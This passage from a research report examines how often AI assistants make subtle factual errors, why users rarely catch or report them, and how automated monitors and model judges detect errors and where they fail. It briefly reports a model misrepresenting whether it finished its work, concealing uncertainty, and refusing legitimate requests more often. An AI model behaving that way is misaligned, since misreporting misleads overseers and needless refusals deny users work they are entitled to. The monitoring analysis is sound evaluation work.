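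Doctors might also be expected to do better, since they know the subject and are responsible for what they send. Some hospitals have tried using language models to draft replies to patients' messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors and other clinicians in these trials used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used. These edits don't prove that anyone found an error, because the drafts were generally longer than replies that clinicians wrote themselves, and some of the edits may only have shortened them.

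Researchers can measure whether users catch errors by planting some. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary-care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before sending the replies. A shop could test its support staff the same way by planting a wrong refund window in a few drafts and intercepting those replies before they reached customers.

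### What people say about checking

Survey results are much more reassuring. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,503 American adults, which Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in May 2025. In the survey, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they check its results, 75% said they check at least some of the time, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

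People who checked said they had seen mistakes before, were using the results at work, or didn't want to look stupid in front of others. Those who didn't check said that they trusted the AI, that they used it only for unimportant things, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it to save time. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the answers. That is reasonable if the answers were right, but someone who had missed several subtle errors would have felt just as reassured.

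Although 75% of people say they check, only one person in 21 found the factual error in Zheng's pilot. Both can be true for several reasons.

Knowing that an AI system makes mistakes doesn't tell a person which sentence is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the same problem in models, which can estimate their average error rate accurately and still be poor at picking out their wrong answers. In one practical scenario from the paper, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding more than half of the correct answers. Similarly, a user who correctly believes that one answer in ten is wrong must either check all ten or guess which one to check.

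In the Google survey, 11% of those who answered the question about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who rely on suspicion may not check an answer whose only errors are hard to detect.

People also mean different things by "checking". Only 25% of the usable answers mentioned comparing the result with another source. Some respondents described reading the text for grammar and tone, or making sure it addressed their request. Neither check would reveal a wrong number in a well-written sentence.

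People often describe their own behaviour inaccurately. In Zheng's study, 143 of the 180 participants said that they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they work with AI, but during the experiment they opened a source for fewer than half of the replies, although each paragraph included the link. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sources would not have contradicted the replies and participants needed only the list of requirements to find the errors.

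Participants' accounts of their checking didn't match Yazan's browser records. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 33 of the 199 participants said they always checked its answers, but 82 had opened an ordinary website for every question, so the mismatch wasn't simply exaggeration. Another 115 said it depended, for example on whether the answer sounded wrong, but only 54 people had used ordinary websites for some questions but not others. Many seem to have described a habit as if it were a response to particular answers. A company that relied on such accounts might conclude that its users check doubtful answers and leave sound ones alone, which the records don't support.

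### Why people who notice an error do not report it

Many people who notice an error never tell anyone who could fix it. *Feedback by Design* interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks.

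Four of the five inexperienced users did not know that they could give feedback, which in this study included telling the chatbot that its answer was wrong. Some also said that ChatGPT had never asked them for any. These users usually gave up on the conversation.

The experienced users knew they could respond but often did something quicker. Eight of the eleven said they just asked again, which one put down to "sheer laziness". Others started a new conversation, tried a different model or corrected the answer by hand. Several could see that something was wrong but found it hard to explain what. When short of time, some skipped checking or did what one called a "gut check" of the overall structure.

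Asking again instead of reporting an error usually makes sense for the user, since a good answer may take ten seconds to get and explaining what was wrong with the first one may take five minutes. But it helps only that user. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that the refund window is 60 days. She doubts it, asks again and gets the correct answer, 30 days. The shop's records show two similar questions and no complaint, and the chatbot may still tell the next customer 60 days.

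Sixteen volunteers are too few to show how common each habit is, but the interviews suggest that how often users report errors depends partly on the product's design. In a second study, the same researchers had 20 people complete tasks with ordinary ChatGPT and with a version that included six aids for giving feedback. People gave more and better feedback with the modified version. The Google survey is consistent with this, since its respondents liked being reminded that they could flag a bad result. They also liked being told to double-check. General warnings that AI makes mistakes were much less popular, perhaps because most people already knew.

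Better feedback tools don't help with errors that nobody notices. Law's experiment suggests that a specific warning next to the wrong claim does far more to make people doubt it, but the system must first find the error itself.

### Whether real users would do better

One objection to all these experiments is that participants had little to lose and knew little about the subject. Yazan's participants earned £0.10 per question, and Zheng's did not risk being locked out of their homes. Most people in Steyvers's study lacked expertise in the academic subjects it covered. People about to spend a lot of money, or who know the field, might read much more carefully. Respondents to the Google survey said they check more when the topic is important, which gives this some support. Zheng and colleagues also accept that their results might differ if participants had something personal at stake.

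The point about stakes holds only if people realise at the time that an answer matters. A customer who asks about refunds while buying a coat probably expects to keep it, so she may not think the answer is worth checking until she wants her money back.

The effect of knowledge is harder to assess. When Yazan's chatbot was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the topic agreed with it more often and were less accurate. However, few people felt very familiar with any of the topics, and feeling familiar with a subject isn't the same as being an expert in it. People who understood terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" did better when the chatbot was wrong. Real experts would presumably do better still, but they would seldom need to ask.

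Some laboratory conditions also make errors easier to notice. Zheng and colleagues told participants to evaluate each reply against the requirements and made them wait at least 20 seconds before moving on. Errors were also far more common than in ordinary use, appearing in two-thirds of the replies in Zheng's study and half of the answers in Yazan's, while OpenAI's figures for major errors in ChatGPT's responses went no higher than 22%. Catching one mistake gives people good reason to look for another, but they may stop looking after a month of apparently good answers, as some of the survey's respondents said they had. It's therefore unclear whether people notice a larger or smaller share of errors in ordinary use than in these experiments.

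The experiments also don't measure whether people discover errors later. The typical session lasted about 20 minutes, but the customer with the coat found out on day 44. People might almost never notice an error like hers when they read the answer, but often notice it a few months later.

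## What real conversations, complaints and outside audits show

Researchers can get closer to ordinary use by checking the answers in real conversations with a model and seeing whether users objected to the wrong ones. This is hard for outsiders because checking takes a long time and the companies behind the big assistants keep most of their records private.

### Errors that users let pass

Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WallM*, got around the privacy problem by running their own assistant. People messaged it on WhatsApp like any other contact, and it answered using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The study covers 96 people from Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States. They asked most often about health, and their questions ranged from what excise duty is to how soon a person can travel after gallstone surgery.

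The researchers took a random 10% of the typed questions from the first three months, about 360. One of them rated each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and a second person checked the ratings. An answer was unacceptable if it was inaccurate, or if it gave outdated information so vaguely that the user couldn't tell. About 9% of the answers, or roughly 32, were unacceptable. The researchers then looked for signs that the user had doubted these answers, such as correcting the assistant, rephrasing the question or asking for a new answer. They found none for nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable answers, around 20.

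Most of the unchallenged errors came well into a user's history, when the novelty had presumably worn off. This makes it less likely that people let the errors pass because they were just trying the assistant out and didn't care whether it was right.

Signs of doubt are only a rough guide to whether users notice errors, so the result doesn't establish that they notice a third of them. A user who spots a mistake may put the phone away, and one who rephrases a question may have found the answer unclear rather than wrong. The assistant also had a "Get Better Answer" button, and requesting or reading these alternative answers made up about a quarter of what casual and regular users did with its buttons and menus. People who pressed it that often would have pressed it after some wrong answers by chance. Since 6% of users sent 80% of the questions, the result may also largely reflect the habits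 of a small group.

Still, these signs of doubt reveal much more than a feedback button, which the developers inside Google rarely clicked. A shop that checked its log for repeated questions could get a clue that something was wrong even if nobody complained. This wouldn't have worked for the customer with the coat, who had no doubts until the clerk turned her away.

The assistant's wrong answers were about current news, product details, online content, local matters and its own design. Many of these facts change often or appear in few documents, like a single shop's refund window.

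In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked a random sample of 50 conversations from PRISM, a research dataset for which 1,500 people in 75 countries answered a survey, chatted with language models and chose between different models' answers. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained at least one error. With so few responses, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The conversations date from late 2023, when GPT-4 and Llama 2 were current, so the result doesn't measure the error rate of today's assistants.

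Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers and nonexistent books credited to real authors. Two errors concerned health. One response understated how many women die from pregnancy in the United States, and another attributed a recommended daily sugar intake to the wrong source. Some of the false figures were "zombie statistics", which even reputable publications such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat. A user who looked one of these up might well have found the same figure in a respectable source.

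Users didn't always notice the errors, and in two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Users' knowledge made a big difference. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up, while another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. As the second case shows, complaints aren't a reliable list of errors, because some users object to true statements.

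Choices like these can also affect later models, because developers train models on people's preferences between answers. If people prefer the answer with more mistakes, training rewards the mistakes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that this may partly explain why some newer models hallucinate more than older ones from the same company. Two cases are far too few to show that, but they do show that wanting the truth doesn't guarantee that people will choose the more accurate answer. When the PRISM survey asked how an AI system should behave, 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, about twice as many as asked for any other quality.

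The fact-check also gives an idea of how long a careful audit takes, since the researchers allowed up to 30 minutes per claim. At 30 minutes per answer, the audit of 300,000 answers in the earlier calculation would take 150,000 hours instead of 10,000. Even with that much time, an obscure but true statement could have counted against a model, because the researchers treated a claim as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source within the limit.

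### What people complain about in app reviews

App stores hold a much larger, public collection of complaints. *My AI is Lying to Me*, a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports* by Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, started with 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps that use AI, written between January 2022 and December 2024. A first keyword search kept about 350,000 reviews that mentioned the AI features. A second, for phrases such as "wrong info", "made up" and "makes no sense", left about 20,000. An algorithm ranked these by how likely they were to describe a hallucination, and two researchers read the top 1,000 and confirmed that 350 of them did.

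Massenon and colleagues put the share of such complaints at 1.75%, or 350 out of 20,000 reviews. This is a minimum, because they read only 1,000 of the 20,000. If genuine complaints were as common in the unread reviews, there would be about 7,000 in total. The true number is probably between 350 and 7,000, because the algorithm put the likeliest candidates first. That is between 0.01% and 0.2% of all 3 million reviews, not counting complaints whose wording the keyword searches missed. The article also reports that 65% of the reviews its algorithm flagged were genuine complaints, although 350 out of 1,000 is 35%, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy.

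| What the reviewer complained about | Share of the 350 complaints |
|---|---|
| False information | 38% |
| Nonsense or irrelevant answers | 25% |
| Invented details, such as sources that don't exist | 15% |
| Self-contradiction, a sudden change of tone, malformed images, or endless repetition | 22% together |

Some app reviews do report subtle errors, such as wrong historical dates, addresses and product specifications, perhaps because users went to the wrong address. But a quarter of the complaints were about nonsense, which any user can spot. We can't tell from the reviews how overrepresented nonsense is, because they don't show how often the apps produced it.

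The small categories may be small partly because of how the researchers searched. Their search phrases covered false statements, nonsense, inventions and contradictions, but none were specifically for malformed images, changes of tone or repetition. The second search could easily have excluded a review that said only "my avatar has three hands".

The same caution applies to the star ratings. Reviews with a confirmed hallucination gave 1.8 stars on average, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. Massenon and colleagues conclude that hallucinations seriously damage users' opinion of an app. This is believable, but their algorithm gave extra weight to low ratings and negative language, so the reviews they read were bound to be unhappy ones. A five-star review that mentioned one wrong date would probably not have made the top 1,000.

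### How OpenAI turns complaints into a test

Besides counting complaints, a company can use them to test new models. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, after removing identifying details. It publishes the results in *system cards*, the documents that describe how it tested a model before release.

The test measures whether the new model's answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the particular error the user flagged. If the flagged answer was "60 days" and the new model says "45 days", which is also wrong, it does well on the second measure and badly on the first. For the August 2026 models, OpenAI had another model with web access look for the errors.

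The table shows how four releases from 2026 did on flagged conversations. The July results come from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, and the September results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Schock's German news report, *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026), describes the card for the November model.

| Model | Compared with | Factual errors on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer |
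| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Roughly 60% fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | GPT-6 Sol | Far fewer |

The July and September models were also significantly less likely than their predecessors to repeat the error the user had flagged. This comparison comes close to checking that a fix works. For Astra, the improvements were largest when the model had little time to reason before answering.

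The results don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong, because OpenAI chose these conversations for being prone to hallucination. They also don't show how much ChatGPT has improved overall, because people can't flag errors they don't notice. A model could get much better on this test while making as many subtle errors as before.

A less obvious reason is that a test built from old failures favours new models. Suppose that models A and B each get a different 1% of questions wrong. A company collects the questions that A's users flagged as wrongly answered and puts them to both models. If A repeats its mistakes, it gets every question wrong, while B gets about 1% wrong. B looks a hundred times better, although the two are equally accurate. The real effect is probably much smaller, because OpenAI's conversations come from several earlier models, and successive models from one company are likely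 to share many weaknesses. But as long as the set includes the predecessor's failures, some of the apparent progress may come from the choice of questions.

The results for GPT-6.2 fit this concern. According to Schock, the model hallucinated far less than GPT-6 Sol on the flagged conversations, but had a comparable error rate on other factual questions and on difficult medical, legal and financial ones. OpenAI may have fixed the kinds of error that users report without affecting the rest, or the flagged questions may have been harder on the older model. Schock adds that GPT-6.2 refuses legitimate requests slightly more often. Refusals contain no false claims, so they could account for a little of the improvement, though they may not involve factual questions. A company that looked only at flagged conversations would have concluded that the new model was much more accurate in general.

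The July card contains another, weaker result that points the same way. OpenAI used the method of Williams and colleagues to simulate the release of GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The simulation predicted that the new model would conceal its uncertainty 10% less often and misrepresent whether it had finished its work about 30% less often. OpenAI also mentions some increases, apparently in fabricated facts, which it didn't consider particularly risky because they are very rare and the model that detects them is not very precise. So GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than its predecessor on flagged conversations, but may have invented facts slightly more often in ordinary ones. OpenAI was looking for deliberate misbehaviour, partly by reading the model's reasoning, so most honest mistakes would not have counted.

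Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Because the flagged conversations are private, nobody outside the company can repeat the test or see which subjects it covers.

### An audit that didn't wait for complaints

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest outside audit of its kind at the time. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They judged whether the facts in more than 3,000 answers were right and supported by the sources, and whether the assistants kept opinion apart from fact and gave enough context.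 The audit did not depend on user complaints, and the journalists knew the subject well enough to catch mistakes that an ordinary reader would miss.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attribution in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing.

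The 20% figure is the relevant one for subtle factual errors. A wrong link under a true statement makes the statement harder to check, but it doesn't mislead the reader about the fact. Outdated information is more interesting because it looks like a correct answer to someone who hasn't followed the story.

The audit has several limitations. It tested assistants from the middle of 2025, and companies have replaced their models several times since. News is also an unusually hard subject for a language model, because the right answer may have changed that day. And broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and object to how the assistants use their work. The journalists' judgements may still be sound, but some of the criteria, such as context, can be applied strictly or leniently.

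The audit also involved no real users, so it can't show how many people would have noticed the errors or how many had already complained about them. The small WhatsApp study is more informative on this point because its researchers checked both whether each answer was wrong and whether the user had objected to it.

### Why the error rates differ so much

The outside checks found errors in 75%, 9% and 20% of answers. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

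The 75% is a share of the responses that made factual claims. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found 9 faulty responses in 50 conversations, or about one for every five or six conversations. The 9% in the WhatsApp study is a share of answers to all kinds of messages, including requests for advice and opinions. Only about 55% of the sampled messages asked for facts. If all the unacceptable answers were replies to factual questions, the error rate for those questions would be about 16%.

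That is still far below 75%, and different standards of judgement probably explain some of the gap. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale counted a response as faulty if it contained a single inexact number, while Eltigani and colleagues asked whether the answer as a whole was acceptable. In the broadcasters' audit, 45% of answers had a significant problem and 81% had a problem of some kind, so counting small faults nearly doubled the error rate. The models also differed, and 12 responses are too few for a precise comparison.

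None of these figures is an error rate for everything people ask. If news made up 5% of an assistant's questions, an error rate of 20% on news would add one percentage point to its overall rate. An audit of news answers would give the same result whether the other 95% of answers were nearly perfect or mostly wrong. To work out an overall rate, an auditor would need to know how common each subject is and how often the assistant gets it wrong. OpenAI's chart of major errors in ChatGPT's responses comes closer because it uses real traffic, but it covers only ChatGPT with browsing switched on, and no outsider could have produced it.

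Complaints can reveal an error that no auditor thought to look for, such as a misstated refund window at one shop, which would never appear in a set of questions about the news. But even 3 million reviews can't provide an error rate, because they leave out correct answers and errors that users didn't notice.

A company with its own logs could use both, as the WhatsApp researchers did. Suppose it checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers, finds 90 wrong, and sees that customers objected to 30 of those. Its estimated error rate would be 9%, and two-thirds of the errors it found would have drawn no visible objection. It could also compare those 60 errors with the other 30 to see which subjects its customers can't judge for themselves, and check more answers on those subjects the following month.

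## How automated monitoring of live answers works, and how well

A person who takes two minutes per answer can check about 30 an hour, so a company that gives a million answers a day can have people check only a tiny share of them. Software can examine every answer, and researchers have developed several methods for flagging those that are probably wrong. Some methods compare the answer with a reference, such as a policy page, while others use no reference and look for signs that the model was unsure.

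Which method would catch the refund error depends on whether the assistant guessed "60 days" or copied it from an old policy page.

### Checking an answer against sources

Most answers contain several statements, and often only one of them is wrong. The shop's assistant might tell the customer she can return the coat within 60 days, she needs the receipt, and the refund will go to her original card. If a program gives the whole answer a single score, the true statements can hide the false one, as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out.

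A claim checker first has a language model split the answer into single claims. It then searches the sources for the passage that best matches each claim. Another model reads the claim and the passage together and estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim. If the probability is too low, the checker raises an alarm. If the first model paraphrases while splitting the answer, it may correct a wrong "60 days" to "30 days", and the checker would then approve a claim that the customer never saw. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* avoids this by instructing the model to copy each claim word for word.

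Some systems also change the answer. The one in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps a claim if it estimates at least a 50% probability that the source supports it. Below that, the simplest version deletes the claim. Other versions replace it with a fragment of the source or have a model rewrite it, and delete it only if the replacement fails the same check. In one case, the system scored the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" at 0.00, and the simplest version deleted it. If only the date or the possible punishment was wrong, the reader lost a true statement as well. A shop using such a system would need to count the deletions, or it wouldn't learn that its assistant kept making the same mistake.

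The sources can come from a new search or be the documents the assistant used to write its answer. Many business assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches the company's documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the customer's question. Comparing the answer with those passages is convenient because the system already has them, and it would catch a guess of "60 days" if the passages had 30. But it only tests whether the answer matches the passages, so "60 days" would pass if the software had found the old policy page.

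A new search might find the current policy or the same outdated page if nobody has taken it down. The web has the same problem on a larger scale, because a claim checker could easily find a respectable source for a "zombie statistic".

Claim checkers also tend to miss omissions. If the assistant correctly says that customers have 30 days to return an item but doesn't mention that sale items are excluded, every claim in the answer is supported, but a customer who bought a coat on sale is still misled.

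### Asking the model several times

When no reference exists, a monitor can ask the model the same question several times. A model that has learned a fact well tends to repeat it, while one that is guessing may give a different answer each time, as in the test with Kalai's birthday. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes an early version of this idea, SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023), which samples several responses to one prompt and treats differences between them as a sign of hallucination.

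Differences in wording can be misleading, however. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), are different sentences that give the same answer. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues proposed *semantic entropy*, which measures disagreement in meaning instead, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The monitor samples several answers, and another model sorts them into groups, placing two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then:

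semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Suppose the shop's assistant answers ten times and says "60 days" six times, "30 days" three times and "14 days" once. The semantic entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. The monitor raises an alarm when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

This method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If the assistant wrongly answers "60 days" ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if it gave the correct answer every time. The model could repeat the error because it learned a wrong figure in training, or because it reads the same outdated policy page each time.

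The share of errors that a model repeats every time depends on which errors are counted. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one small model's hallucinations on a reading test were identical in all ten runs. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at errors to which a model had given an average probability of at least 95% per word or word piece. In 68.4% of these cases, the model gave the same false name each time it was asked again. The two results fit together reasonably well, because such confident errors made up only about 5% to 16% of wrong answers from the five assistant models tested in the second paper.

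Huang and colleagues also compared each model before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. On the same 22,267 factual questions, the models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after post-training. Semantic entropy's *AUROC* also fell from 78% to 51%. AUROC, the usual score for detectors, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so a coin toss scores 50%. Other remedies, such as telling the model to be careful or asking it to reconsider, removed at most about 8% of the confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of the correct answers.

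These were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models behind the big commercial assistants are much larger and may behave differently. The drop still matters because the public only uses models that have been through post-training. Confident errors were also most common on fairly obscure subjects, which readers are least able to judge.

Rewording the question can expose some repeated errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that persist in every wording of a question from those that disappear in at least one. If the assistant says "60 days" when a customer asks how long she has, but "30 days" when she asks whether day 45 is too late, the contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. An assistant that reads the old policy page would probably say 60 days both times, so rewording would not expose the error.

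In longer answers, an error can be harder to detect when it follows from an earlier one. Once the assistant has written "60 days", it may add that a customer who bought her coat on 1 March can return it until 30 April. That date follows from the false figure, so it will probably vary little between samples. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy for false claims in long answers by four models. Entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series, and there were almost four times as many of these later claims. If the monitor caught the first error, a careful reviewer would still find the rest, so the damage is greatest when the monitor misses the first one too.

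### Reading uncertainty from inside the model

A model assigns a probability to each word or word piece it writes, and its layers produce long lists of numbers as it does so. Both can contain signs of uncertainty that the text doesn't show. The simplest method flags an answer if its words had low probabilities. A more elaborate one trains a *probe*, a small program that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using the layers' numbers. Training it requires answers that someone has already marked as right or wrong.

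Probes need little extra computing once they are trained. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one kind, introduced by Kossen and colleagues in 2024, that estimates semantic entropy from a single answer, without asking the question repeatedly. Another kind predicts whether the model will answer correctly using only its activity while it processes the question. This could let an assistant pass a customer to a member of staff before it starts to answer.

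*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers for each detector. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Question answering | Answers from supplied documents |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement of how sure it is | 62–68% | 60–68% |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between repeated answers) | 63–74% | 61–71% |
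| Semantic entropy | 59–66% | 51–61% |
| Low word probabilities | 67–76% | 62–74% |
| Best detector of internal activity for each model | 78–82% | 70–84% |

The last row makes the detectors look better than they would in use, because it shows the best one for each model, chosen after the test. The researchers also trained the probes on part of each dataset, so the probes could learn from questions like those in the test. A company would have to choose a detector in advance and use it on whatever its customers asked. For some of the models, the eight detectors that used internal activity did no better on average than simpler methods at question answering. On summaries of news articles, no detector scored above 70% with any of the four models.

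None of these detectors explicitly compares an answer with the documents, so the right-hand column shows only how well signs of uncertainty reveal when an answer departs from the documents. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, decided which answers were wrong, so any wrong answer it missed counted as correct.

Huang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that internal signals can catch the most confident errors. They converted the activity in each layer into a prediction of the next word and found that confident wrong answers formed in much the same way as confident right ones, and at the same late stage. A trained probe might detect differences that this technique misses. But if the assistant copies "60 days" from an old policy page, it is following the document as it should, and there may be no uncertainty to detect.

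Limited access also makes monitoring harder. A shop that uses a provider's model over the internet typically receives the text and perhaps some word probabilities, but not the model's internal activity. The provider has that activity but doesn't know the shop's refund policy.

### Repeating test questions on a schedule

A shop can also write a list of questions with verified answers and ask the live assistant those questions every night or every week. A program compares each reply with the verified answer and with earlier replies. This is a good way to catch changes in the replies, for example after the provider updates the model or someone edits the shop's documents. If the shop had asked about refunds once a week, and the assistant had consistently said "60 days" from 5 March, the shop would have known about the error by 12 March instead of 28 April.

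Intermittent errors take longer to catch. If the assistant says "60 days" only one time in ten, asking once a week would take ten weeks on average to catch the error. Asking five times a week raises the chance of catching it in a given week from 10% to 41% and cuts the average wait to about two and a half weeks.

The test can't catch an error on a subject that isn't on the list, or an error in the list itself. If the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the verified answer, the test will pass replies that say 60 days and flag those that say 30. Over time, results on the list may also stop representing the rest of the system, because engineers fix the answers to listed questions first. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to score well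 on it.

There is little evidence on how often to repeat such tests. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners haven't settled the right frequency or which events should trigger a new round. It seems sensible to run the test after every known change to the model or the documents, and also on a schedule, because a shop may not hear about every change its provider makes.

### Why most alarms can be false

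Even a monitor that looks very accurate can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 1% of answers are wrong. The monitor flags 90% of the wrong answers, which is its *sensitivity*, and clears 95% of the correct ones, which is its *specificity*. In 10,000 answers:

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
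| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. The monitor wrongly flags just 5% of correct answers, but there are 99 times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

The monitor is still useful. A person who checks its alarms finds an error in about every six or seven answers, compared with about one in 100 when checking at random. But most alarms are false, and a subtle error looks like a good answer. After a few hours of false alarms, many reviewers would probably start to dismiss real ones. At a million answers a day, the monitor would raise 58,500 alarms, which would take 1,950 hours to check at two minutes each.

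Existing detectors that rely on uncertainty are much weaker than this example. The best ones in Li and colleagues' test had an AUROC of about 80%. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 80% would catch only about a third of the errors while flagging 5% of correct answers. About 6% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

The share of alarms that are real also falls as the model improves. With 10% of answers wrong, the monitor in the table would produce 900 real alarms and 450 false ones, so two-thirds would be real. If the developer then cut the error rate to 0.1%, there would be 9 real alarms and about 500 false ones. Reviewers might conclude that the monitor had broken, although it would be working as well as before.

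### Working out the true error rate

The share of answers that a monitor flags isn't the share that are wrong. In the example, the monitor flags 5.85% of answers when only 1% are wrong. If the company knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for this. The flagged answers consist of the errors that the monitor catches and the correct answers that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

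Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 / 0.85, which is 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

A small error in the assumed specificity changes the result a lot. If the company assumed the monitor cleared 96% of correct answers instead of 95%, it would estimate an error rate of about 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. If it assumed 94%, the estimate would be slightly below zero.

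To measure specificity to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 46,000 correct answers. The estimated error rate could then still be off by up to about 0.24 points, not counting any uncertainty about the sensitivity. Checking about 7,000 answers at random would measure a 1% error rate just as precisely without any monitor. The larger study could be worthwhile if the company reused the result for months, but the specificity may change whenever the model, the subject or the style of the answers changes. For rare errors, then, a monitor is better for finding examples than for measuring how common they are.

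### When the judge has the same blind spots

Many automated monitors use a *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers. A judge can read far more than a person can, but it may have learned the same false facts as the model it grades, or have trouble with the same kinds of reasoning. The September 2026 experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, mentioned in the discussion of double-checking, gives some direct evidence on this.

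The researchers started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. They then used a model to insert four kinds of error: reversed cause and effect, wrong names or numbers, missing essential details, and reversed logical conditions. In one example of a missing detail, the model removed the word "inactive" from a command to delete inactive users, so the command would delete all users. In an example of a reversed condition, it changed an answer to allow an installation only for people who were not administrators.

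The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B revise the faulty answers, once without help and once with simulated user feedback that explained the fix. They repeated the test with real complaints from public collections of conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then chose the better answer in the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem.

| Model and type of error | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
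|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | Under half | About four-fifths | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In the remaining cases, the judge chose the answer that still had the problem or called a tie. On planted errors, it did well with problems that Qwen3-8B couldn't fix alone but not with those that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix. This is probably because the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is much more capable than Qwen3-8B but closer in ability to Gemini 3 Flash, and had trouble with the same problems. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, accuracy was 68% instead of 81%. A stronger judge therefore helps, but a company that already uses one of the best models may not have a much stronger one available.

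Blind spots are only part of the explanation. When the same judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by a planted error, it chose the original 97–99% of the time. Two rewritten answers differ throughout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge tended to favour changes in style over corrections of substance.

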